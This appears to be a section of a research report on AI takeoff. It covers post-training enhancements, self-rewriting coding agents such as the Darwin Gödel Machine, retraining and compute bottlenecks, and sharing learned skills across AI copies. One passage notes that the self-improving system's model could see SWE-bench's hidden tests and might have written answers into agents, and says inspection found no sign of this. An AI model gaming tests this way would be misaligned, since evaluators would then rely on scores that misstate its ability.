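R1's gains on these tests are hard to compare with the gains from a bigger training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with compute *C*, measure its score with the enhancement, and estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to get the same score:

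compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

If an enhancement raises a score as much as five times the training compute would, its gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five kinds:

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | more than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
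| Prompting | Asking the model to think step by step | more than 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding (a program that organizes the model's work) | An agent with a memory that learns from its mistakes | more than 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing between solutions | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | more than 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
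| Better data | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a gain of 5 equals about eight months of progress and a gain of 20 equals about 16 months. The further training usually took less than 1% of the original compute, though R1's took 5%.

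These are rough estimates because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' results. Many are lower limits. For example, the small model that learned to use tools beat one trained with about 20 times as much compute, but nobody had tested how much larger a model would have to be to match the small one.

The gains also apply mostly to particular tasks. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. The gains of several enhancements can't simply be multiplied together. When researchers combined the cleaned data with a vote among several answers, the gain rose from more than 67 to more than 2,000 in mathematics, but only from about 5 to more than 6 in science.

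Developers have since moved toward much more reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours, nearly three times as many as R1's reinforcement learning and data preparation, and on newer chips. Those two steps made up about 5% of R1's total compute, including base model training.

The best share for reinforcement learning probably rises with the budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found this by fitting a formula to pretraining and reinforcement learning and using it to compare 400 ways of splitting each budget. The result is an extrapolation, but it suggests that 5% would be too little for a company with far more compute than DeepSeek.

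### An agent that rewrites its own code

A company can also improve an AI system without further training. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which includes its instructions, tools and memory. The scaffold is ordinary code, so the agent can edit it.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that rewrites itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for almost any real change, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version instead.

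The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent then edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement, leaving the underlying language model unchanged. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

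The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score and on how many working children it already has:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. Once it has four working children, its weight falls to 0.1, which is still twice the weight of a childless agent that scores 20%. The system therefore favors good agents but still sometimes picks weak ones. This mattered in the main experiment, where the best agent descended from two versions that had scored worse than their own parents.

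After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a smaller set of 50 tasks, on which the first agent scored 14%.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
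|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The comparison with the first agent doing all the editing is the most useful for understanding takeoff. That version has no feedback loop, because the agent making the improvements never gets better at it. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the complete system, so the feedback loop accounted for about a third of the gain and the rest came from repeated editing and testing.

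The system mostly found improvements that human engineers already use. It learned to view and edit parts of a file, to try a task several times and to have a language model pick the best attempt. The first agent was deliberately simple, which left a lot of room for improvement. The final agent was about as good as the best open-source agent whose score the SWE-bench team had checked, but not as good as the best proprietary agents.

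Only 51% of the agents the system created on SWE-bench could still edit code, and the rest were useless as parents. One run took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in language model fees. The model that suggested improvements could see SWE-bench's hidden tests, which might have let it write answers to specific tasks into the agent. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this.

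The improvements transferred unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its language model, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. But on Polyglot, the improved agent raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. The system had evolved the Polyglot agent with o3-mini and may have mainly fixed that model's weaknesses.

Later systems can edit more of the self-improvement process. People wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for keeping agents and picking parents, and the system could not change them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 successor that can also edit its procedure for modifying itself and that improved in several domains. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents partly by the whole family they belong to,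 and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task.

### Upgrades between training runs

The FTM ties capability to the effective compute of the largest training run. R1 doesn't fit this well, because DeepSeek made a much better model from an existing base model with only 5% more computation. A modeler who estimates software progress only from the efficiency of initial training runs would leave this improvement out of the forecast.

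A trend based on the abilities of finished AI systems already includes gains from further training of the same base model. Davidson and Houlden include these gains in their estimate of *r*. The AI Futures Project extrapolates METR's time horizons, which measure finished systems, including reasoning models. Adding R1's gain over its base model to either forecast would count it twice.

The trend still doesn't show when such gains arrive. A company could get an enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 in about two weeks rather than eight months, and use the better AI in its research for the months in between.

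These takeoff models also ignore how long it takes to train a large AI model. They calculate capability as if a company always had a new AI model trained with its latest software, which makes their forecasts too fast. Cheap upgrades like R1 reduce this error by bringing real progress closer to the smooth curve the takeoff models project, but they don't necessarily push progress above it.

Progress would rise above the curve if AI found an unusually large enhancement, or many ordinary ones at once. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 20 on all cognitive tasks would cover 1.3 orders of magnitude, about a third of Davidson's effective FLOP gap. That would take about three years off his toy calculation, or 16 months at the recent pace. None of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues studied in 2023 was this general, so this case is optimistic.

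Post-training enhancements also make it harder to know how capable a model will become after its release. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so an enhancement at 1% of that cost would be $500,000, and one at 0.01% would be $5,000. Many more people can afford these amounts than can afford to train a frontier model. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a "safety buffer" by applying protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

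### Diminishing gains and rising costs

Reinforcement learning gives smaller gains as a company spends more on it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits this curve to the share of tasks a model passes:

pass rate = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the upper limit it approaches with training, *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and *B* sets how quickly the gains come. At *C*_mid, the model has made half the possible gain. If *B* is 1, three times that compute gives 75% of the gain and nine times gives 90%. But the limit applies to one model, one training method and one set of tasks. A model that has reached its limit on easy mathematics may still have a lot to learn from harder problems.

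The quality of the base model also limits the gains. DeepSeek attributes part of R1's success to the large amount of mathematics and code in its base model's training data, which let the model produce plausible answers for reinforcement learning to select from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that, with the same amount of reinforcement learning, models that had done better in initial training scored higher afterward, and models trained on more data improved faster.

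Editing the scaffold may have a similar limit. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that an agent with a fixed language model must eventually reach a ceiling, although new tools could help it get past earlier plateaus. In tests of 30 agents built on one family of models, most agents failed on 23 of the 55 tasks. More copies or attempts would help little with such tasks if the agents share the same weaknesses. Bobadilla-Suarez proposes an experiment to test the argument about scaffolds but has not run it.

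A better base model would raise the limit on performance, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that the best performance coding agents can reach rises as models improve. In the SWE-bench experiment, the improved scaffold added 30 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 40 with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Enhancements and better base models can therefore strengthen each other, but a company that stops training base models will probably run out of large upgrades.

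Reinforcement learning also needs tasks with answers that software can check reliably. When DeepSeek trained R1 using a second model's ratings of how helpful its answers were, the ratings eventually rose while R1's programming got worse. DeepSeek therefore limited this kind of training to a few hundred steps. A possible shortage of data is one reason Lifland expects automated coders later than the AI Futures Model projects. If companies have to build a new set of tasks for every skill, upgrades could arrive much more slowly than R1's 12 days of training suggest.

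Some enhancements also increase the compute needed to run AI. If each answer takes ten times as much compute, a fixed number of chips can support only a tenth as many AI researchers. With the AI Futures Model's parallelization penalty, a tenth as many workers provide about a third as much effective labor. The enhanced researchers would have to be about three times as productive to make up the difference.

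The cost of the extra training is growing too. DeepSeek could have spent 19 times as much on R1's extra training before it cost as much as the base model. Starting from that ratio, a company that increases this spending tenfold each year and keeps its base model the same size will spend as much on extra training as on the base model in about 15 months. Until then, reinforcement learning can grow much faster than the company's total compute, so some of the recent fast progress may be a one-time catch-up. After that, further growth in reinforcement learning requires more chips or less compute for base models, and each upgrade becomes another large training run.

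## How much retraining and large experiments slow self-improvement

Takeoff models usually leave out the roughly three months it takes to train a leading AI model. Before training, a company also has to test each new algorithm on chips that are in short supply. These two constraints make a software intelligence explosion slower than takeoff models project, unless AI researchers find ways around them.

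### Retraining in theory and in a spreadsheet

Davidson estimated how training time affects a software intelligence explosion in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note for Forethought whose conclusions he calls tentative. He starts with an explosion that needs no retraining and estimates how many times software must double before progress is twice as fast. His best guess is about five doublings, but it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

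He then adds retraining as a second step in each cycle, so both steps must run twice as fast for the overall pace to double. Five doublings of software double the speed of research. One more doubling lets the company train an equally capable model with half the compute, which can halve the training time. Progress therefore becomes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer. The training time halves only if engineers can spread the run over enough chips.

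Retraining slows the fastest explosions most. If one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace of progress, retraining makes it take two. Davidson and Houlden's median values imply a much gentler acceleration, with software's growth rate proportional to *S*^0.05. Doubling the pace would then take 20 doublings without retraining, and an extra one would add only 5%.

Davidson also simulated an explosion in a spreadsheet and found a much larger effect. The simulation begins when a company finishes training the first AI that can fully automate AI research, after a 100-day run of 10^29 FLOP. In the version without retraining, the company uses all of that computing capacity for research, and every discovery improves the AI researchers immediately. In the version with retraining, half of the capacity goes to research and half to continued training with the latest algorithms. The AI becomes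 more productive as its total effective training compute grows, but the original 100-day run makes up most of that total at first, so after 60 days that total has grown by only about 60%.

The table shows how many months each simulation takes to reach infinite software efficiency. The first column is a measure of how gradually progress accelerates, and the second is the matching value of *r* in Eth and Davidson's simple feedback loop, where the number of doublings is *r*/(*r* − 1).

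| Software doublings needed to double the pace | *r* | First doubling with a fixed AI workforce (months) | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the intelligence explosion about three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30 days. With a 100-day run, only extreme parameter values produce an explosion in under 10 months. Part of the slowdown comes from Davidson's assumption that retraining takes half the chips away from research.

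The theory and the spreadsheet differ because they assume different starting points. In the theory, companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time AI fully automates research. In the spreadsheet, AI research is already about ten times as fast as in 2025, but a training run still takes 100 days. Retraining would therefore slow takeoff most if AI automated research too suddenly for companies to have shortened their runs first, as would happen after a surprise breakthrough.

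Davidson intends the version without retraining to represent improvements such as better prompts, better tools and cheaper inference, and perhaps further training of an existing model. If every improvement were of this kind, an explosion at an *r* of 1.5 would take 5 months instead of 16. A real company would also make improvements that require full retraining. A round of further training can be short, as DeepSeek's 12 days of reinforcement learning for R1 show, but there is a limit to how much a company can improve one base model.

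### What a shorter generation time does

Generation time is how long one round of AI improving AI takes. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats it as a neglected parameter that largely determines what kind of intelligence explosion is possible.

Suppose that each round doubles an AI's ability. The growth over a year is then 2^(12/*T*), where *T* is the generation time in months:

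| Generation time | Rounds in a year | Growth in a year | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 2 times | 0.3 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 times | 0.6 |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 times | 1.2 |
| 1 month | 12 | 4,096 times | 3.6 |

Halving the time between model generations doubles the orders of magnitude gained in a year, provided that each generation still achieves as much. A shorter generation may achieve less because it leaves less time for research. If a 12-month generation raises ability by 100% and a 6-month generation by 50%, two short generations give a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, only slightly more than the 2 from one long generation. Cutting training time helps more when the company was waiting for the model to finish than when it needed the time to find new ideas.

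The standard growth models treat improvement as continuous rather than happening in rounds. When *r* is above 1 in these models, ability reaches infinity on a particular date, called a singularity. Nobody expects this literally, but the equations may still describe the steep climb before some limit slows growth.

A process with rounds of fixed length can never reach infinity on a particular date, because only a finite number of rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. If an AI's ability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and so on, it would be about 310 times as great after a year, but there would still be no singularity. A singularity requires the rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months. If round *n*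 instead takes 12/*n* months, so that the rounds take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity.

A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity, and according to the paper such a minimum is very likely. Replacing today's chip-printing technology could take decades and designing a better initial training run takes months, while an agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of gains. In the scenario the paper describes as plausible, growth is at first exponential, at the pace of human research. It speeds up as generations get shorter, settles into a faster exponential when they reach their minimum length, and levels off near some limit on ability.

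A minimum time per round can matter well before the limit. Suppose that each round doubles ability, the first takes 100 days, and every later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten rounds, which make the AI about 1,000 times as capable, take about 200 days. A one-week minimum per round raises the total only to about 230 days, but a 30-day minimum nearly doubles it to 390.

The paper does not conclude that takeoff will be safe or slow. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without accelerating it further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. The paper also warns that growth over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out a singularity, because the outcome depends on what happens later. It suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and reinforcement learning. Those figures would show whether Davidson's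 100-day or 30-day column is closer to reality.

### When chips limit research

Even with instant retraining, AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. How much this slows them depends on whether labor and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a company short of chips can compensate with more thinking, for example by designing each experiment more carefully. If they are complements, extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do until an experiment finishes.

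The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other. When labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimizing company uses *σ*% more compute per worker. The two inputs are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The AI Futures Model's equation for experiment throughput expresses this measure as *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

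If *σ* is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however much labor a company adds. With equal weights and equal starting amounts of both inputs, unlimited labor raises it by at most a factor of 2^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)):

| Elasticity *σ* | Largest gain from unlimited labor |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

So the ceiling can still be high when inputs are complements. The AI Futures Model's default *ρ* of −0.155 corresponds to a *σ* of about 0.87, which would put the ceiling near 90 with equal weights.

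Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case means for a software explosion with a fixed number of chips. In the notation of Davidson and Houlden, and with their median values, the results are:

- If *σ* is above 1, labor ends up doing almost all the work, and progress accelerates if *λ*/*β* is above 1. The ratio is 0.6/0.25 = 2.4.
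- If *σ* is exactly 1, the condition is the one Davidson and Houlden use, and *r* is 1.2.
- If *σ* is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This response implies a *σ* of about 2.6, so labor and compute would be strong substitutes.

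In their second version, the relevant input is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training run. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages as the largest runs grew. This version's estimate is −0.10, which the model doesn't allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

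The two estimates lead to opposite forecasts, and the data are too weak to show which is right. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments per company, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls from 2.6 to 0.9 when compute prices are calculated differently, which puts it just below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes.

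Whitfill and Wu later joined a larger group that described these findings as inconclusive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. This is nearly the reverse of the ratio that Whitfill and Wu assumed. The error would not matter if the actual ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

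Cunningham and colleagues propose a better test, in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute and compares their progress. A cheaper version would use AI workers instead of people. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

They also made a rough estimate of the whole feedback loop, using Epoch AI's capabilities index. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in effort has yielded roughly 1% more efficiency. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points, so raising it by one point takes about 15% more efficiency. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each additional point must raise research productivity by at least that much. They estimate that it has raised productivity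 by about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on how much faster engineers report working. That would make the loop about 60% as strong as it needs to be, though they think it has been getting stronger.

### Why Davidson expects a weaker bottleneck

Davidson thinks scarce compute would slow a software explosion but probably not prevent it. He and Houlden estimate a 60% chance of accelerating progress, after accounting for a fixed supply of experiment compute.

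The historical record is evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck. If companies could run only a constant number of near-frontier experiments, as Whitfill and Wu assume, and extra labor were useless without more of them, research effort would not have grown since 2014. Algorithmic progress should then have slowed, because ideas get harder to find. But Cunningham and colleagues describe it as smooth and steady, so either the number of useful experiments grew or people found ways to learn more from each one.

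Whitfill and Wu treat all researchers as identical, so in their model more labor only means more people competing for the same chips. But an AI with better research taste would get more out of the same experiments.

The debate is still open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent model of the feedback loop, covers only whether AI can replace human thinking and leaves compute bottlenecks to future research.

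### Research that needs fewer chips

Lifland raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff partly because companies with vast amounts of AI labor could shift to research that needs less compute. The AI Futures Project's model assumes research will keep needing its current balance of labor and compute.

In Davidson and Houlden's equation, such a shift would raise labor's share of research, *α*. If *α* rose from 0.5 to 0.6, *r* would increase from 1.2 to 1.44, and the pace of progress would double after about 9 doublings of software instead of 20. But some of the shift may already be in the estimates, because companies have been adjusting their research to the prices of labor and compute for years, and *σ* measures how much they adjust.

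The benefit also depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that they often can if researchers tune the small models thoroughly. Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. A badly tuned small model can therefore hide how a design would perform at scale.

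Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the performance of one with 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable pattern. With 64, a pattern appeared, and with 256, the predictions were accurate. The smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, and about 65,000 of those runs use as much compute as training one model with a billion parameters.

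They then tested the method on where to put the layers that keep the numbers inside a transformer in a stable range, a question the field had taken nearly three years to settle. Their small experiments favored the design the field had chosen, and together used as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. Tuning hundreds of small models is tedious for people but would suit a large AI workforce, so this result is good evidence for Lifland's argument.

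This evidence is limited, though, because Lourie and colleagues already knew the right answer, and one way of fitting their data suggests that the worse-performing design would do better at larger sizes. Their predictions also became unreliable much beyond a tenfold increase in size, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about 1,500 times as large as their biggest model. The method does not work for research on better training data, because it compares models trained on the same data.

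Some of the most important past discoveries showed their full value only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the main design for language models before 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimate that it would have needed about 77 times as much at 2017 compute levels. A small experiment would probably have identified the better design but greatly underestimated its advantage.

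In another case, small experiments led to the wrong conclusion. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to increase a model's size much faster than its training data, so developers trained early language models on too little data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two recipes perform about equally well at the sizes Kaplan tested but diverge at larger ones. The errors came partly from methods that distort results for small models, so more careful small experiments might have caught some of them.

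If discoveries like these keep needing large experiments, AI researchers might speed up only the parts of AI development that can be tested with small ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making inference efficient, where results are quick to check, than with designing new architectures. They describe the likely result as a growth spurt. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, training would become only twice as efficient, and further progress would again depend on large experiments.

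## Skills learned by one copy and given to all

A company that is short of chips gets more out of each experiment if all its researchers learn from the result. People pass on such lessons slowly, through papers, meetings and years of training. Copies of an AI model might share them in hours, and takeoff models leave out most of how much this could speed up progress.

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton traces the ability to share learned skills to hardware. Digital computers can run exactly the same model on many machines. Thousands of copies can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so every copy benefits from all the data. If a machine instead learned as a brain does, by exploiting the quirks of its own circuits, its knowledge would work only on those circuits. A newer machine could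 learn to imitate its answers, but Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

If 10,000 copies each work for one day, they collect about 27 years of experience between them. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which a central AI sends out specialized copies of itself and absorbs what each one learns for the whole company to use. Patel argues that societies produce more ideas when they have more people and when knowledge flows easily between them, and that an AI company would have far more workers and share knowledge far more easily. He is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right.

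Hinton uses this kind of sharing to explain why models like GPT-4 know thousands of times more than any one person. But that sharing happens during training, when many chips process different data and combine their weight changes, so the trends in takeoff models already include it. Takeoff models leave out what copies could learn after training, while doing research or working for customers. A company could pool this experience by having copies share notes and tools, by training a common model on records of their work, or by merging the weights of copies that have trained separately.

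### Shared notes and skill files

A skill file is a written procedure or small program that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Adding one doesn't change the model's weights, so a company can give every copy a new skill as soon as the file exists. *SkillClaw* (2026) describes a system that revises a shared set of skills using records from many users' separate agents. Records from many users show where a skill works and where it fails, while one user's sessions are rarely enough to tell whether a fix works in general or only for that user.

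A new copy of an agent can immediately benefit from lessons learned in earlier runs. *Synergy* (2026) compared an agent that started a benchmark with no experience to an identical agent that first received such lessons. Without the lessons, about one task in five ended worse than if the agent had done nothing. The lessons almost eliminated these failures. However, the earlier runs used the same benchmark, so the lessons may have suited its tasks unusually well.

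*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that share experience with agents that do not. It builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose self-editing agents learn only from their own line of descent. If an agent in one branch invents a useful tool, agents in the other branches never see it.

Weng and colleagues' system picks two parents in each round from an archive of earlier agents, using this score:

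score = success rate × √novelty

Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent can solve differs from the sets solved by the four agents most like it. An agent with a 60% success rate and a novelty of 0.25 scores 0.30, while one with a 50% success rate and a novelty of 0.49 scores 0.35, so the system favors the weaker but more unusual agent.

Each parent contributes the history of changes to its code, its attempt at a task it failed, the log of that attempt and the result. Both parents then study the pooled records, and each produces an edited version of itself.

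In the comparison system, each round had a single parent, which had access only to its own records. Both systems created 60 agents for SWE-bench Verified and 40 for Polyglot, and used the same language models for the same share of the run. A full run cost about $13,000 per system on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot, mostly for testing the agents.

| Measure | Shared records | Separate branches |
|---|---|---|
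| SWE-bench Verified, best agent | 71.0% | 56.7% |
| Polyglot, best agent | 88.3% | 68.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fifth-best agent | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Useful tools in the best SWE-bench agent, out of nine | 8 | 5 |
| Earlier agents that contributed to the best SWE-bench agent | 17 | 9 |
| Rounds needed to repair a deliberately broken agent | 1.4 | 5.0 |

Sharing helped by spreading tools between branches. The best agent in the separate system lacked four of the nine tools, although other branches of that system had already explored them. The improvements from sharing carried over when Weng and colleagues replaced the language model with other GPT and Claude models.

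The size of the gain is uncertain. Weng and colleagues report no repeated runs for the main scores, and their rule for choosing unusual parents may explain part of the difference. The two SWE-bench scores also seem to come from different sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and 71.0% is exactly 355 of them, but no whole number out of 500 gives 56.7%. That score fits 34 out of 60, the number of tasks in the early stages of testing.

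How agents share what they learn also matters. In *OpenKAGE*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) put groups of three agents in separate Minecraft worlds for 30 game days. Each agent kept a private diary and shared general lessons and working programs with its group. Every two days, the system combined duplicate lessons within each group and resolved contradictions.

The hardest goals included obtaining obsidian, which takes a long chain of tools and steps. Of 30 agents with the full system, 6 succeeded, compared with 2 of 30 without sharing. When agents shared their lessons word for word, without merging them, none succeeded. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the unmerged notes described the same failure many times and left little room for the rule that would have prevented it. These differences could be due to chance, and Yuan and colleagues say the tests do not show which component was responsible.

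The programs spread more easily than the lessons. In every version of the full system, more than 60% of the skill programs that agents ran came from another agent. Yuan and colleagues also gave one group's accumulated knowledge to a new group that used a different, weaker language model. Seven of the nine new agents obtained diamonds, compared with three of nine that started without this knowledge. A different model can therefore use the same notes and programs, while a change to one model's weights is of no direct use to a model with a different design.

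### Training one model on many copies' work

Patel doubts that notes are enough to pass on a skill. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone, each of whom tries to play, writes notes for the next and leaves. However long the line gets, no notes will let the next student play well on the first try. Similarly, two agents in the Minecraft tests that shared lessons word for word had complete instructions for making obsidian and programs to match, but they followed the instructions for days and still failed.

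Training a model on its copies' experience puts the skills they learn into its weights. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes tests with up to 96 two-armed robots that ran the same model. The robots repeated tasks such as packing a phone and its accessories into a box, and people marked each attempt as a success or a failure. When an attempt failed, the system searched the fleet's successful attempts for moments that resembled the last few seconds before the failure. It then trained the model more heavily on those moments and sent the updated model back to the robots.

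With 96 robots collecting data, the success rate for packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, and the average across five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The researchers measured these rates on two robots that had collected none of the training data. Larger fleets generally did better when each robot spent the same time collecting data. A fleet of 16 reached only 86.7% on phone packing.

Pooling data did not always improve the model. When the 16-robot system trained equally on all successful attempts, without searching for ones related to its failures, its success rate fell to 64.2%, well below the starting point. Fleets of eight made the model worse on two of the five tasks, possibly because they had too few varied successes to learn from. Sending out new versions too often also lowered the success rate, which was 86.7% with an update every 500 training steps and 75.0% with one every 100.

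The robots' model could change while they worked because they practiced one task at a time and had a steady supply of clear results. Language models have to keep a much wider range of abilities. Continual learning means learning from a stream of new experience without losing old skills. Its main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the weights held before. Companies therefore freeze a model's weights when they release it. Chatbots that remember a user usually do so through a separate database of earlier conversations.

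Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published in early 2026, describes several ways to reduce how much a model forgets when it learns something new. Developers can mix old training data with new, or add small trainable layers on top of frozen weights. Google's Nested Learning gives a model fast layers that change immediately and slow layers that keep older knowledge. But Google tested it on models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the estimated trillion in Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

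Researchers disagreed about how soon continual learning would be solved. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought that larger systems would eventually behave as if they could learn continually, without a special method. In the summer of 2026, Patel was still describing continual learning as a future development.

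Until it arrives, a company can still train on its copies' experience by collecting records from deployed copies and including the useful ones in the next round of further training. Kokotajlo's idea of learning from all the deployed copies could work this way. Each lesson reaches the other copies only after the next round, so the speed of sharing depends on the generation time.

Continual learning would also let models improve while they are deployed. The model with the most users would collect the most feedback, improve fastest and attract more users. Patel expects this to push companies to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it, and a company that waited that long would miss months of learning from users.

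### Merging separately trained weights

Patel admits that pooling many separately updated models may be harder than updating one model for each user, though he expects researchers to solve this too. The arithmetic shows why it could be hard. Suppose that *N* copies start from the same weights *θ*₀, and that copy *i* has weights *θᵢ* after training on its own task. The difference *τᵢ* = *θᵢ* − *θ*₀ is its task vector. A simple way to merge the copies is:

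*θ*_merged = *θ*₀ + *s* × (*τ*₁ + *τ*₂ + … + *τ_N*)

Averaging the copies' weights means setting *s* to 1/*N*. This works well when the copies learn similar things, because the average preserves the changes they share. Low-communication distributed training relies on this. Several data centers each train a copy for many steps, average their changes, and start again from the result. But if 10,000 copies each learn a different skill, averaging keeps only a ten-thousandth of each change.

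Setting *s* to 1 keeps every change at full size but lets the changes interfere with one another. In the simplest kind of model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs *x*. On copy 1's task, the merged model's output is:

*x*₁·*θ*_merged = *x*₁·*θ*₁ + *x*₁·(*τ*₂ + … + *τ_N*)

The first term is what copy 1 would have answered, and the second is interference from the other copies. The interference disappears if the other copies' changes don't affect the response to copy 1's inputs, so a few unrelated skills might merge well.

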